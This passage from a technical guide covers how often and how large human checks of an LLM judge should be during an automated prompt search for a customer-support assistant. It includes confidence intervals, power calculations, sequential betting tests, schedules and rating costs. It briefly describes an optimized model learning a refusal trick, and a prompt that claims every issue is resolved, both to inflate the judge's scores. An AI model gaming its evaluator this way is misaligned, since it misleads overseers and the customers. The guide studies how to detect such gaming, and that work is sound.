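|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 85% | 96% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, did no better than the standard interval on the synthetic data. Arawjo advises against them when there are fewer than 100 items.

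The Wilson interval is easy to calculate. With x matches in n ratings,

centre = (x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84)

margin = 1.96 × √(np(1 − p) + 0.96)/(n + 3.84)

The Wilson interval moves the centre towards 50%, as if the team had seen about two more matches and two more mismatches. If the judge and people match on 28 of the 30 replies in the fixed comparison set, the standard interval runs from 84% to an impossible 102%, while the Wilson interval runs from 79% to 98%. With 85 matches in 100 ratings, the two intervals differ by only about a point at each end.

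The score gap is a difference between paired pass-or-fail results. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for such differences because it contained the true difference at least 90% of the time in every case he tried. The method adds one reply to each type of disagreement and two to the total. In the earlier example, where the judge alone passed 10 of 100 replies and people alone passed 2, this changes the score gap from 8 ± 6.6 points to 7.8 ± 7.0.

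### Detecting a drop

A check can miss a drop even when its margin is narrow. The usual approach is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and a 20% chance of missing a real drop, which statisticians call a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The 5% applies to each check, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks in a run.

To detect a fall from p₀ to p₁, the team needs an alarm threshold between the two levels. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold must be 1.645 standard errors below p₀. For 80% power, it must also be 0.842 standard errors above p₁. The drop has to be large enough to fit both distances, which gives

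n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]²

A check needs 91 ratings to detect a fall from 85% to 75%. The threshold is then about 78.8%, 6.2 points below the old level and 3.8 points above the new one.

This calculation treats the 85% as exact. That is reasonable if it comes from thousands of ratings, or if the team is testing against a fixed minimum it has set itself. If it comes from an earlier sample of the same size, both samples contribute error. With p̄ as the average of p₀ and p₁, each sample then needs

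n = [(1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]²

| Fall in agreement | Ratings needed if the starting level is exact | Ratings needed in each of two equal samples |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 70% | 43 | 95 |
| 85% to 75% | 91 | 197 |
| 85% to 80% | 342 | 714 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes nearly four times as many ratings. Detecting the fall to 75% takes 197 ratings in each sample at 80% power and 273 at 90% power.

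A growing score gap can be hard to detect. In the invented example where prompt B ends every reply by saying the issue is resolved, the gap rises from 3 points to 11 and the share of disagreements rises from 15% to 23%. An 11-point gap would seriously mislead the search, but detecting that change takes about 355 ratings in each of two equal samples.

### The first check should be the largest

The team compares every later check with the first. If the first sample overestimates agreement by 4 points by chance, each later check will appear to show a 4-point fall, and repeating the later checks won't correct the error. A larger first sample makes this less likely and allows every later sample to be smaller. The table shows how many ratings the team needs to detect a fall from 85% to 75% with 80% power.

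| Ratings in the first check | Ratings in each later check | Total for the first check and five later ones |
|---|---|---|
| 197 | 197 | 1,182 |
| 300 | 142 | 1,010 |
| 400 | 125 | 1,025 |
| 1,000 | 102 | 1,510 |

If five checks follow the first, the total number of ratings is lowest when the first check uses 300 to 400. A larger first check saves few ratings later, because each later check would still need 91 even if the starting level were known exactly.

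The first check also needs replies that nobody used to tune the judge. Suppose the team tests five judge prompts on 100 rated replies, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. The best of them could easily score 89% by luck. A later check on fresh replies would then show a drop even though the judge had not become less accurate. Arawjo warns that even reading the disagreements and adjusting the judge's prompt counts as tuning.

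Choosing among more judges also takes more ratings. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use separate groups of human labels to propose panels of judges, fit a rule that combines their scores, and choose the best panel and rule. Their bound on the loss from a wrong choice is proportional to √(log C/n), where C is the number of candidates and n is the number of labels used to choose. Keeping that bound the same with 21 candidates, as in one of their comparisons, takes about 4.4 times as many labels as with two.

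### Replies to the same message

All these figures assume independent ratings. Replies to the same customer message aren't independent, because a message that is hard to judge tends to cause disagreements whichever prompt answers it. If r is the correlation between matches on two replies to the same message, and people rate k replies to each message, the variance of the average is larger by a factor called the design effect:

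design effect = 1 + (k − 1)r

The design effect compares the variance of the sum of a message's k ratings with what it would be if the ratings were independent. If each rating has variance σ² and any two have correlation r, the variance of the sum is kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ². Dividing this by kσ², the variance for independent ratings, gives a design effect of 1 + (k − 1)r.

For example, people might rate five replies to each of 40 messages. With r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 ratings are as informative as 91 independent ones, and the margin of error for agreement grows from 4.9 points to 7.3. The correlation could be higher, since scores on the same item had a median correlation of about 0.75 in Arawjo's benchmark data. Matches between a judge and a person may be less correlated, but at 0.75 the 200 ratings would be only as informative as 50 independent ones.

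The team can estimate r from messages with two rated replies. If the replies were independent, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of these messages would have one match and one mismatch. At 85% agreement, that is 25.5%. If the observed fraction is only 18%, the estimate of r is 1 − 18/25.5 ≈ 0.29.

A random sample can have the same problem. Each round of the support run uses 20 prompts to answer the same 100 messages. In a random sample of 200 of those replies, each reply shares its message with an average of about 1.9 others in the sample. With r = 0.3, the sample gives about as much evidence about future messages as 128 independent ratings. Rating one reply to each of 200 new messages avoids this loss.

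Ratings by the same person can also be correlated, because some raters are stricter than others. If four people rate 50 replies each, a correlation of 0.02 gives a design effect of 1.98, which nearly halves the effective sample size. Having more raters each rate fewer replies reduces this loss.

When the team compares two prompts, correlation between replies to the same message helps, because each message's difficulty largely cancels out. Arawjo recommends collecting human labels for the same items under every condition. If the leading prompt answers the same messages that the original prompt answered at the first check, and the correlation r is 0.3, detecting a fall from 85% to 75% takes roughly 140 messages instead of 197. The team must keep these messages out of the search throughout the run.

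### One rating each or two

With 200 ratings, the team could cover 200 replies once each or 100 replies twice each. Rating more replies gives a more precise estimate of the judge's agreement with individual raters, and the design effect measures how much more precise it is.

When two people rate one reply as pass or fail and disagree, the judge matches exactly one of them. If raters disagree on 12% of replies and the judge matches each rater on 85%, the correlation between matching one rater and matching the other is 1 − 12/25.5 = 0.53. Rating 100 replies twice then measures the judge's agreement with raters about as precisely as rating 200/1.53, or about 131, replies once.

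| | Replies rated | 95% margin for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One rating each | 200 | 4.9 points |
| Two ratings each | 100 | 6.1 points |

Second ratings are still necessary to measure the human ceiling. They also make sense when suitable replies are scarce. If the assistant has produced only 60 refund replies, the best use of another 60 ratings is to rate each reply a second time. For an ordinary check, rating a quarter of the replies twice, as suggested earlier, is a good compromise.

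### Stopping a check early

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. If the judge and people match on only 60 of the first 100 replies, the answer may already be obvious, and the team may not want to pay for another 100. But if the team calculates an interval at ten evenly spaced points during a check, the chance that at least one of them misses the true match rate is about 19%, not 5%. Stopping at the first striking result makes the team more likely to report one of those misses.

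Gao, Hu and colleagues designed their adaptive-auditing method so that the audit can stop at any point. Items arrive one at a time, and several cheap language-model judges score each one. At first, every item has the same chance of going to a person. Once people have labeled at least 30 items, the software fits a model to the labels so far and predicts how uncertain each new item's human label is. Items with less predictable labels get a higher chance of human review, and the software scales the chances to fit the budget, which was 20% of items in the main experiments. A random draw then decides whether a person sees the item.

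In a simulation, this rule needed about 10% fewer labels than giving every item the same chance of being labeled. Basing the chances on disagreement between the judges did much worse.

The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that the software updates as labels arrive. With at least 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true rate, so the team can check the interval after each label and stop at any time.

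For each possible agreement rate, such as 70%, the method tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and makes a series of bets that this rate is wrong. If the true rate is 70%, the bets are fair, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Once the gambler reaches $20, the method rules out 70%. The interval covers all the rates it has not ruled out.

Gao, Hu and colleagues used the 870 human labels mentioned earlier to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people on Chatbot Arena. They estimated agreement at about 62%, with a margin of about 5 points, using 21% fewer labels than the best rival method needed. For the same margin, their method needed 15% fewer labels to estimate the political leaning of news articles and 17% fewer to estimate how many headlines contained misinformation.

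Those savings are relative to other methods that allow stopping at any time. A simple random sample with a size fixed in advance would need only 1.96² × 0.62 × 0.38/0.05² ≈ 362 labels for the same margin. The team's simulations suggest that the method needs most of the extra labels to allow stopping at any time. It needed 620 labels for a margin of 5 points when it allowed this, but only about 500 for a margin of 3.5 points when it computed a single interval at the end.

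Continuous monitoring is therefore a poor choice for a check of 200 replies. The support team could instead plan to check the results twice, after 100 and 200 ratings, and use a 97.5% interval each time, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.24. The chance that at least one interval misses the true agreement rate is then at most about 5%, and the final margin grows only from 4.9 points to 5.7. If the judge agrees with people on 65 of the first 100 replies, the interval runs from 54% to 76%. A team that needs at least 80% agreement could stop there, because the whole interval is below 80%.

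Like the adaptive method, the two-look plan needs all the replies to come from one unchanging source. If the search replaces the leading prompt halfway through a check, and agreement is 88% on the first prompt's replies and 78% on the second's, the combined 83% is not the agreement rate for either prompt. The team should freeze the candidate, the judge and the rating instructions until the check is over. The search can continue during the check if people rate stored replies from the frozen version in random order.

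### Whether 100 to 200 ratings are enough

Common advice is to have people rate 100 to 200 examples. The table shows the chance of detecting various changes with samples of that size, using a one-sided 5% test and one reply per message.

| Change since the first check | 100 ratings at both checks | 200 ratings at both checks | 400 ratings at the first check, 200 at the later one |
|---|---|---|---|
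| Agreement falls from 85% to 70% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| Agreement falls from 85% to 75% | 55% | 81% | 90% |
| Agreement falls from 85% to 80% | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Score gap grows from 3 to 11 points | 37% | 59% | 67% |

With 100 ratings at each check, the team would miss a 10-point fall almost half the time, so a result of "no significant change" is weak evidence that the judge is still reliable. Using 200 ratings is enough to detect a fall of that size, but not a 5-point fall or a growing score gap like prompt B's.

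Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition. That minimum concerns statistical validity, and a valid estimate can still be too imprecise to use. With 30 ratings at each of two checks, the chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75% is about 25%.

Prediction-powered inference can make the estimate of the human pass rate more precise, but the judge's scores alone cannot show whether a person would agree with them.

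These calculations depend on how many ratings go to the leading prompt, which gets only 130 of the 200 in the split suggested earlier. After a first check of 400 ratings, 130 are just enough to detect a fall from 85% to 75% with 80% power, but too few for detailed findings about particular kinds of reply. If people pass 78% of the 130 replies, only the 29 or so that they fail can be used to estimate specificity, and a measured specificity of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points. Measuring specificity to within 10 points would require about 93 failed replies, which at that pass rate means rating more than 400.

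## How often to check

Even a check large enough to detect a 10-point fall in agreement will miss one that happens a round later. If the next check is 20 rounds away, the fall will go undetected until then. Checking more often shortens this delay, but each check uses up human ratings and adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What can trigger a check

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
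| Rounds completed | Raters' time is easy to plan | Some rounds change the replies much more than others |
| Candidates tried | Tracks how hard the run has selected on the judge's score | Ignores what the candidates are like |
| Rise in the judge's score | Responds to sudden jumps | Misses a decline in quality while the score is flat |
| Distance from the starting model | Measures how much the outputs have changed | A harmless change of style can look large |
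| Change of judge | Catches a break in the scores | Does not respond to changes in the replies |
| Measured error | Responds to actual disagreement with people | Needs a steady supply of human ratings |

In reinforcement learning, the number of training steps can be a poor guide to how far the model has moved. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the starting model. In some experiments they adjusted the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target.

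The support team can estimate a similar distance because the same model writes the replies under every prompt. The team takes replies written under the current prompt, calculates the log probability of each under the current and original prompts, and averages the difference. This requires a model that reports token probabilities. A large distance is a reason to look at the replies, but it isn't evidence that the judge has become less accurate, because a prompt that only adds bullet points to the replies could also produce a large distance.

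A rise in the judge's score is easier to monitor, but luck inflates the winning score in each round, so the judge should score the leading candidate again on new messages. With 1,000 messages at each of two points in the run and a pass rate near 80%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a 5-point rise is probably not due to chance. A rise that large is a good reason to check whether people also see an improvement.

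### Why the intervals can lengthen

The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows quickly at first and then very slowly as n increases. This suggests checking the judge each time the number of candidates tried has grown by a fixed factor, such as each time it doubles.

| Candidates tried | KL divergence | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.20 |
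| 64 | 3.17 | 1.34 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.36 |

Going from 64 candidates to 256 adds about as much distance as going from 256 to 1,000, although the second step requires nearly four times as many additional candidates. Checks spaced evenly by distance therefore come after roughly 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,000 candidates. A team that wants shorter steps can check at each doubling, which adds about 0.69 to the distance once the number of candidates is large.

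The support run tries 800 prompts over 40 rounds, which gives a distance of 5.69 by this formula. The first round accounts for 36% of that distance and the first three rounds for 55%. With a check every ten rounds, the first check would come after the run had covered most of the distance.

The formula is only a heuristic for prompt search. It assumes that all n candidates are independent draws from one fixed source and that the judge picks the best. In the support run, each round's prompts are edits of the current leader, so the source changes whenever the leader does. If every round were a fresh best-of-20 selection, each would add at most 2.05, and the total could grow in equal steps to 82 over 40 rounds. Evenly spaced checks would then make more sense. Real searches probably fall between these two cases, because many rounds produce no new leader. The formula also measures how unusual the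 selected prompt is among the candidates, not how much its replies differ, and one added sentence can change every reply.

Lengthening the intervals between checks is risky if the model learns a trick late in the run. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model probably learned its refusal trick between steps 700 and 1,000 of 1,200. With checks at steps 150, 300, 600 and 1,200, the longest gap would have covered that whole period. It is safer to cap the intervals and to bring the next check forward when the judge's score jumps.

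### Schedules that developers have used

Ziegler and colleagues tied human labelling to the progress of training. Their judge was a reward model, and before each training episode they required a minimum number of human labels:

l(n) = l₀ + (L − l₀) × [1 − (1 − n/N)²]

Here n is the episode about to start, N is the total number of episodes (2 million), l₀ is the number of labels collected before training, and L is the final number of labels. If the number of labels fell below l(n), training paused until people caught up.

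The required number of labels rises at a rate of 2(L − l₀)(1 − n/N)/N per episode. This rate starts at twice the average and falls to zero at the end, so people supply most labels early.

| Training completed | Share of the additional labels required |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 94% |

The team trained the reward model once before the first episode and retrained it 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts. If the retrainings came at intervals of one-twentieth of the additional labels, 15 fell in the first half of training and the last came 78% of the way through. After the last retraining, the reward model stayed fixed while the language model kept training against it, so no retraining would have corrected a late exploit of the kind Liu and colleagues found.

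Ziegler and colleagues measured progress with separate comparisons, which they collected at a constant rate throughout training rather than on this schedule. People saw two outputs from the original model and two from the current one, and chose the best of the four. Their choices were used to estimate how often the current model beat the original. It makes sense to collect ratings for training a judge early, because they remain useful for the rest of the run, but ratings that measure the current candidate are useful only if they are recent.

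For summarizing Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained with continued labelling over the one trained with all labels collected at the start 71% of the time. For continuing a text in a positive or descriptive style, labelling everything at the start worked about as well. The style tasks needed only 5,000 comparisons, compared with 60,000 for summarization, so continued labelling may have mattered less there because it was easier to learn what people wanted.

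Other developers have collected ratings on a fixed schedule or with each new version of the model. Meta collected human preferences in weekly batches while training its Llama 2 chat models, because it expected the reward model's accuracy to fall quickly if it was not trained on the newest chat model's outputs. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. For Llama 3, it collected new preferences in each of six rounds of training.

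*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system on the shopping app Taobao. A judge helps select the system's training data. At each major version update, experts label recent outputs, and the developers compare these labels with the judge's verdicts. They retrain the judge if its performance has dropped substantially. Major versions are natural points for a check, but in an automated search, hundreds of small changes can accumulate without anyone declaring a new version.

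*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a more frequent schedule. The developers had about 900 human-labelled explanations when online tests began, and people rated about 300 more each week during the tests. The developers retrain the judge if agreement falls, and they gradually update the benchmark with the new labels. If agreement had been 85% on 900 independent ratings, one week's 300 would be enough to detect a fall of about 6 points with 80% power.

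Han and colleagues evaluated their model automatically every two steps of a 120-step run but reported comparing the judge with the annotator only once, on finished results. That was reasonable for a judge used only after training, but it would be a weak check for a run guided by the judge's scores.

### Fixed intervals or error triggers

Kleinkop and colleagues compared updating a judge's prompt on a fixed schedule with updating it in response to measured errors. Each test used a stream of 500 conversation turns from shopping chatbots. The judge scored every turn from 1 to 5, and the average of three human ratings was available immediately afterwards. At each update, an optimizer revised the prompt using recent turns and their human ratings.

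Under the fixed schedule, the first update came after 20 turns, and each later interval was 1.5 times as long as the previous one. With intervals rounded up to whole turns, updates came after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. Under the alternative, an update occurred whenever the judge's mean absolute error over the last w turns reached a threshold τ. The window then emptied, so the next update came only after at least w new ratings. The team tried windows of 20 and 50 turns and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 points.

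After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores in the stream. The table shows the judge's median error over the whole stream for two optimizers. GEPA revises a prompt after a language model reflects on past errors, while Rubric Synthesis rewrites only the scoring rubric.

| Schedule | Error with GEPA | Error with Rubric Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 20, threshold 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
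| Window of 20, threshold 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Window of 50, threshold 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Window of 50, threshold 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The 0.59 figure is uncertain because another table in the paper lists 0.55 for what appears to be the same condition, and the paper does not explain the difference. All four error-triggered settings beat the fixed schedule with GEPA on either figure, but the smallest advantage is only 0.01 points if 0.55 is correct.

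The best setting also made the most updates. Its threshold of 0.4 was below the judge's average error of 0.47 to 0.49, so it probably triggered often even when nothing had changed. With a window of 20, it could have made up to 25 updates, compared with six on the fixed schedule. The results therefore support updating often, but they don't show that an error trigger beats a fixed schedule with the same number of updates. Testing a fixed update every 20 turns would have helped show whether the improvement came from the trigger or from the more frequent updates.

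Updates on the fixed schedule did not fully restore the judge's accuracy after the shift. The next table gives its error relative to that of the original prompt, which the researchers left unchanged for comparison. The first two columns of results come from the same kind of stream as above, and the third comes from a stream with a different mix of scores.

| Part of the stream | GEPA | Rubric Synthesis | Rubric Synthesis, other stream |
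|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the shift | 53% lower | 58% lower | 55% lower |
| Just after the shift | 1% lower | 12% higher | 78% higher |
| After the next update | 17% lower | 11% lower | 106% higher |
| After the last update | 16% lower | 25% lower | 36% lower |

In the last column, the judge's error was more than twice that of the original prompt even after an update. The data used for the update may explain this. By default, the update at turn 265 wrote its revised prompts using turns 164 to 265, half of which came before the shift, and tested them on turns 96 to 163, all of which did. A prompt that suited the new conversations could easily have lost in that test. After an abrupt shift, an update needs enough post-shift ratings both to write the new prompt and to test it.

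Every combination of the two judge models and six optimizer settings beat the original prompt by the end, though most had a smaller advantage than before the shift. The comparison of schedules was much narrower, with one judge (GPT-5.4-nano), two optimizers and three samples of one kind of stream.

The study differs from an optimization run in two more important ways. The researchers imposed the shift, whereas a search causes its own by optimizing the judge's score. They also had immediate human ratings for every turn, while the support team has people rate a small share of replies and may wait days for the results. The team can use an error trigger to decide when to repair the judge, but not when to collect the ratings needed to calculate the error.

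Short windows are also noisy. Suppose the judge's true agreement with people is 85% and agreement of 75% or lower in a window triggers an update. Chance alone would trigger an update in about 17% of windows with 20 ratings and about 3% of windows with 50.

### False alarms over many checks

If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent tests have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A team that tested ten times during a run and stopped at any alarm would therefore abandon about 40% of the runs in which nothing was wrong.

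The support team compares every later check with the same first check, so its tests aren't fully independent. If the first sample overstated agreement, several later checks may raise false alarms for that one reason. This makes the overall chance of a false alarm lower than 40%, but it also makes a second alarm weaker confirmation than one from an independent test would be.

Testing after every new rating can cause frequent false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a monitor that repeatedly re-scored stored outputs with known human ratings and applied a 5% test to the latest results after each re-scoring. Although the judge never changed, the monitor raised an alarm in 75% of simulated streams of assistant answers and 67% of streams of summaries.

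The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For five tests with an overall rate of 5%, each test uses 1%. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each test. The team has to fix the maximum number of tests in advance.

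The correction makes real falls harder to detect. With 130 ratings after a first check of 400, the chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75% drops from about 80% to about 60%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 260 ratings.

A two-stage rule avoids collecting 260 ratings at every check. The team first has people rate 130 replies and tests the result at 5%. If that test raises an alarm, people rate a second random sample of 260, which the team tests separately at 5%. If the starting level were exact, both tests would give a false alarm in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of healthy checks, or about 1.2% of runs with five checks. Error in the starting level measured at the run's first check raises these rates, so a sample of 400 or more is still worthwhile for that check. The second sample must contain new replies and not be pooled with the first, because pooling would carry over the chance error that may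 have caused the alarm.

### A test that stays valid at every look

If the team doesn't know in advance how many checks it will make, it can extend the betting method described earlier from a single check to the whole run. The gambler now bets against the claim that the judge is still good enough and carries the money over from one check to the next.

Suppose the claim is that the judge and human raters disagree on at most 15% of the leading prompt's replies, and the team mainly wants to detect a rise to 25%. The gambler starts with $1. Each disagreement multiplies the money by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67, and each match multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88.

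At a true disagreement rate of 15%, the average multiplier is

0.15 × (0.25/0.15) + 0.85 × (0.75/0.85) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The game is therefore fair, and at any lower disagreement rate the gambler loses money on average. At most one gambler in 20 can reach $20, because if more did and stopped there, the average holding would be over $1, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with $1. An alarm at $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole run.

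If disagreement really has risen to 25%, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by an average of

0.25 × log(1.67) + 0.75 × log(0.88) ≈ 0.034

per rating. Reaching $20 means growing by log 20, or 3.0, which takes roughly 90 ratings. With these multipliers, the money tends to grow only when agreement is below about 80%. That suits a team that would continue at 80% and stop at 75%.

The test remains valid if the prompt changes between checks. The claim being tested is that disagreement was no higher than 15% for each leading prompt the team checked, and the game remains fair as long as that is true. An interval that pools ratings from different prompts lacks this protection. The calculation requires a random sample with one reply per message, and an uneven sample needs a weighted version. The 15% is a fixed standard, not an estimate from the first check.

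If the gambler has only one account, opened at the start, it loses nearly everything while the judge is working well, and the gambler has to win that money back before an alarm is possible. The team can instead divide the $1 between the checks it expects to make. With five checks, it opens a new account with $0.20 at each check and keeps the older accounts running. The total, including money not yet staked, is still a fair game that starts with $1, so the alarm level stays at $20. In this invented example, people rate 100 replies at each check, and disagreements become more common from the third check.

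| Check | Disagreements | One account from the start | Total with new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | $0.03 | $0.81 |
| 2 | 16 | $0.003 | $0.62 |
| 3 | 26 | $0.14 | $12.63 |
| 4 | 27 | $15.21 | over $1,000 |

The single account has not raised an alarm after the fourth check. With new accounts, the alarm comes during the fourth check, probably within the first few dozen ratings. The Bonferroni correction would have raised an alarm at the third check, because the probability of 26 or more disagreements in 100 is 0.3% if the true disagreement rate is 15%. The Bonferroni correction is usually the better choice when the number and size of the checks are known in advance. The betting test is useful when the team wants to add checks freely or stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

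Li applies the same principle to the judge's scores on a fixed set of stored outputs whose human ratings don't change, so no new human ratings are needed. Each criterion has two accounts, one for bets that the judge has become more lenient and one for bets that it has become harsher. With five criteria there are ten accounts, and an account must reach $100 before it triggers an alarm, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate within 10%. The size of each bet depends on earlier results, so bets stay small while the judge's scores are stable. False alarms occurred in 3% of simulated streams.

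Li's test also detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which changed average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor had 200 stored outputs and re-scored one after every five new items. It detected the switch in 97% of streams of assistant answers and 83% of streams of summaries, typically after 100 to 110 re-scorings. A standard change detector with a controlled false-alarm rate detected it in only 8% and 40%, respectively. With 50 stored outputs and one re-scoring per 20 items, Li's test detected the switch in only 7% of streams.

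Stored outputs cannot reveal the exploitation of an unchanged judge, so the support team still needs human ratings of new replies.

### A schedule for the support assistant

For the 40-round support run, a reasonable schedule is:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before round 1 | People rate 400 replies from the original prompt |
| After every round | The judge re-scores those 400 replies, and someone reads ten new replies if there is a new leader |
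| After every fifth round | The judge scores the leader's replies to 1,000 new messages |
| After rounds 3, 10, 20, 30 and 40 | People rate 200 replies, 130 of them from the leader |
| The judge's pass rate on new messages has risen 5 points since the last check | The team holds a check immediately |
| The judge's model or instructions have changed | The team holds a check before the search resumes |

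The check after round 3 comes early because by then the run has tried 60 prompts and, by the best-of-n formula, covered just over half its total distance. After round 10, the gaps between checks stop growing, so a late exploit can affect the search for at most ten rounds before people rate the results. The last check should use the exact prompt the company plans to deploy.

At $0.01 per call, re-scoring the stored replies costs $4 a round. Because the replies are the same each time, the team can compare the judge's verdicts one by one. A few verdicts will differ between runs even if nothing has changed, so the team should score the set twice before round 1 to count how many do. Many more changes in a later round, especially if most are in the same direction, suggest the provider has altered the model.

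Reading ten random replies guards against gross failures. If 30% of replies contain a new trick, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will contain it. If only 10% do, the chance is 65%. The reader still has to recognise the trick, and should look for repeated phrases, unusual openings and claims to have solved the problem. A suspicious pattern is enough reason to run a check early.

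The team should allow for two unscheduled checks in its false-alarm calculation, bringing the total to seven. With the two-stage rule and an exact starting level, seven checks would give a false-alarm rate of about 1.7% for the run. If the team uses the Bonferroni correction instead, it should run each test at a significance level of about 0.7%. If it needs more than two extra checks, the judge or the search is probably too unstable for this schedule, and the team should pause the run to find out why.

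The team can skip a scheduled check if neither the leading prompt nor the judge has changed since the last one. Rating more of that prompt's replies would make the earlier estimate more precise, but the team may prefer to save those ratings for the next leading prompt.

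## What the checks cost and how to divide a budget

At $2 a rating, the human checks scheduled for the support assistant cost more than four times as much as the judge's scores during the search. If a quarter of the replies get a second rating, the first check of 400 replies takes 500 ratings, and each of the five later checks of 200 takes 250. That makes 1,750 ratings, or $3,500, compared with $800 for the judge's scores. The judge's extra scoring between checks adds about $240.

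### What a team pays for

Most of the money goes on rater time. A support rater who earns $24 an hour and takes five minutes to open the order record and judge a reply costs $2 per rating. The other items are easy to forget. These are invented but plausible figures for one later check:

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 200 at $2 | $400 |
| Second ratings | 50 at $2 | $100 |
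| Third ratings where two people disagree | 6 at $2 | $12 |
| Expert verification with no time limit | 20 at $10 | $200 |
| Total | | $712 |

Qualifying the raters is a separate cost. Having four support raters each practise on 20 replies adds $160 before the first check, which is cheap because the company already employs them.

Screening raters who are strangers can cost more than the ratings themselves. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, paid people to sort uses of "they" in Reddit comments into three kinds. Crowd raters who reported skills in English cost about $0.41 per item. Hartmann kept only the more accurate half of those who had passed an attention test, which left 18 of the 41 and raised the cost of each usable rating to $0.93. Local students cost $0.69 per item, but the same selection kept only two of the seven, which would put their usable ratings at about $2.40.

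The crowd raters averaged 68.5% accuracy before this selection, while the best language model reached 94.5%, so checking that model against unscreened crowd raters would mostly have measured the raters' mistakes.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Simple labels are cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $416 for labels on 5,000 TikTok comments, or $0.083 per comment. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports £0.41 for three crowd ratings, including platform fees, or about $0.18 per rating.

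Qualified raters aren't always much more expensive. *LexPilot* (2026) hired two people with master's degrees in law through a Chinese annotation service at $15 an hour. Each reviewed 800 legal consultations in 15 hours, at $0.28 per consultation, but they only had to decide whether the client had given enough information. Scoring a whole text takes longer. *RAVEL* (2026) paid writing experts $10 to score nine model-written texts, or $1.11 per rating. Two experts scored each text, so each text cost $2.22.

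Long expert work is much harder to price. For the top of the market, *Metric Match* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, with some tasks taking several hours. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 per human judgment, but only as an illustration.

The table shows the cost of 250 ratings at these prices. The last two rows are based on an assumed half hour of expert time per rating.

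| Kind of rating | Price each | 250 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple crowd labels | $0.08 to $0.18 | $21 to $46 |
| Short legal texts, law graduates | $0.28 | $70 |
| Crowd ratings after selecting raters | $0.93 | $233 |
| Model-written texts, writing experts | $1.11 | $278 |
| Support replies, own staff | $2.00 | $500 |
| Long work at $15 an hour | $7.50 | $1,875 |
| Long work at $500 an hour | $250.00 | $62,500 |

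Much of this range comes from differences in how long a rating takes. A team can estimate its own price more reliably by timing a few people on 20 outputs than by borrowing a figure from another task.

### The cost of waiting

In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, crowd raters finished each study within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks. In *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), 23 hired annotators took eight business days, including set-up, to convert exam documents into structured text. Pausing an optimization run five times for human ratings, at two days each, would add ten days.

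Pausing a training run for a check costs whatever the team keeps paying for during the pause. For example, if the run uses eight rented processors at $3 an hour each, keeping them idle for two days costs $1,152. If the team has to pay for them anyway, it may as well continue training and discard the later steps if the check fails.

The team pays per call in the support run, so a pause adds no expense and only delays the launch. If the team continues instead, and each round takes three hours and $20 of judging, it will complete 16 rounds in two days for $320. With a 10% chance that the check fails and the team has to discard those rounds, the expected waste is 0.10 × $320 = $32. A pause makes sense only if a two-day delay would cost the company less than $32.

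Slow ratings also make scheduled checks less effective. If checks are ten rounds apart and the results arrive 16 rounds later, an exploit can affect the search for 26 rounds. Booking the raters in advance can reduce this delay. At five minutes each, 250 ratings take 21 hours, so four support staff could finish in a working day.

### The square-root rule

To estimate how good one candidate is, a team can combine many judge scores with a few human ratings. Landesberg and Narayan derive a rule for dividing the money between them. Suppose the judge scores n answers at a price of a each, and m of those answers also get a reference label at a price of b each. The variance of the corrected average is roughly

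variance = V_e/n + V_c/m

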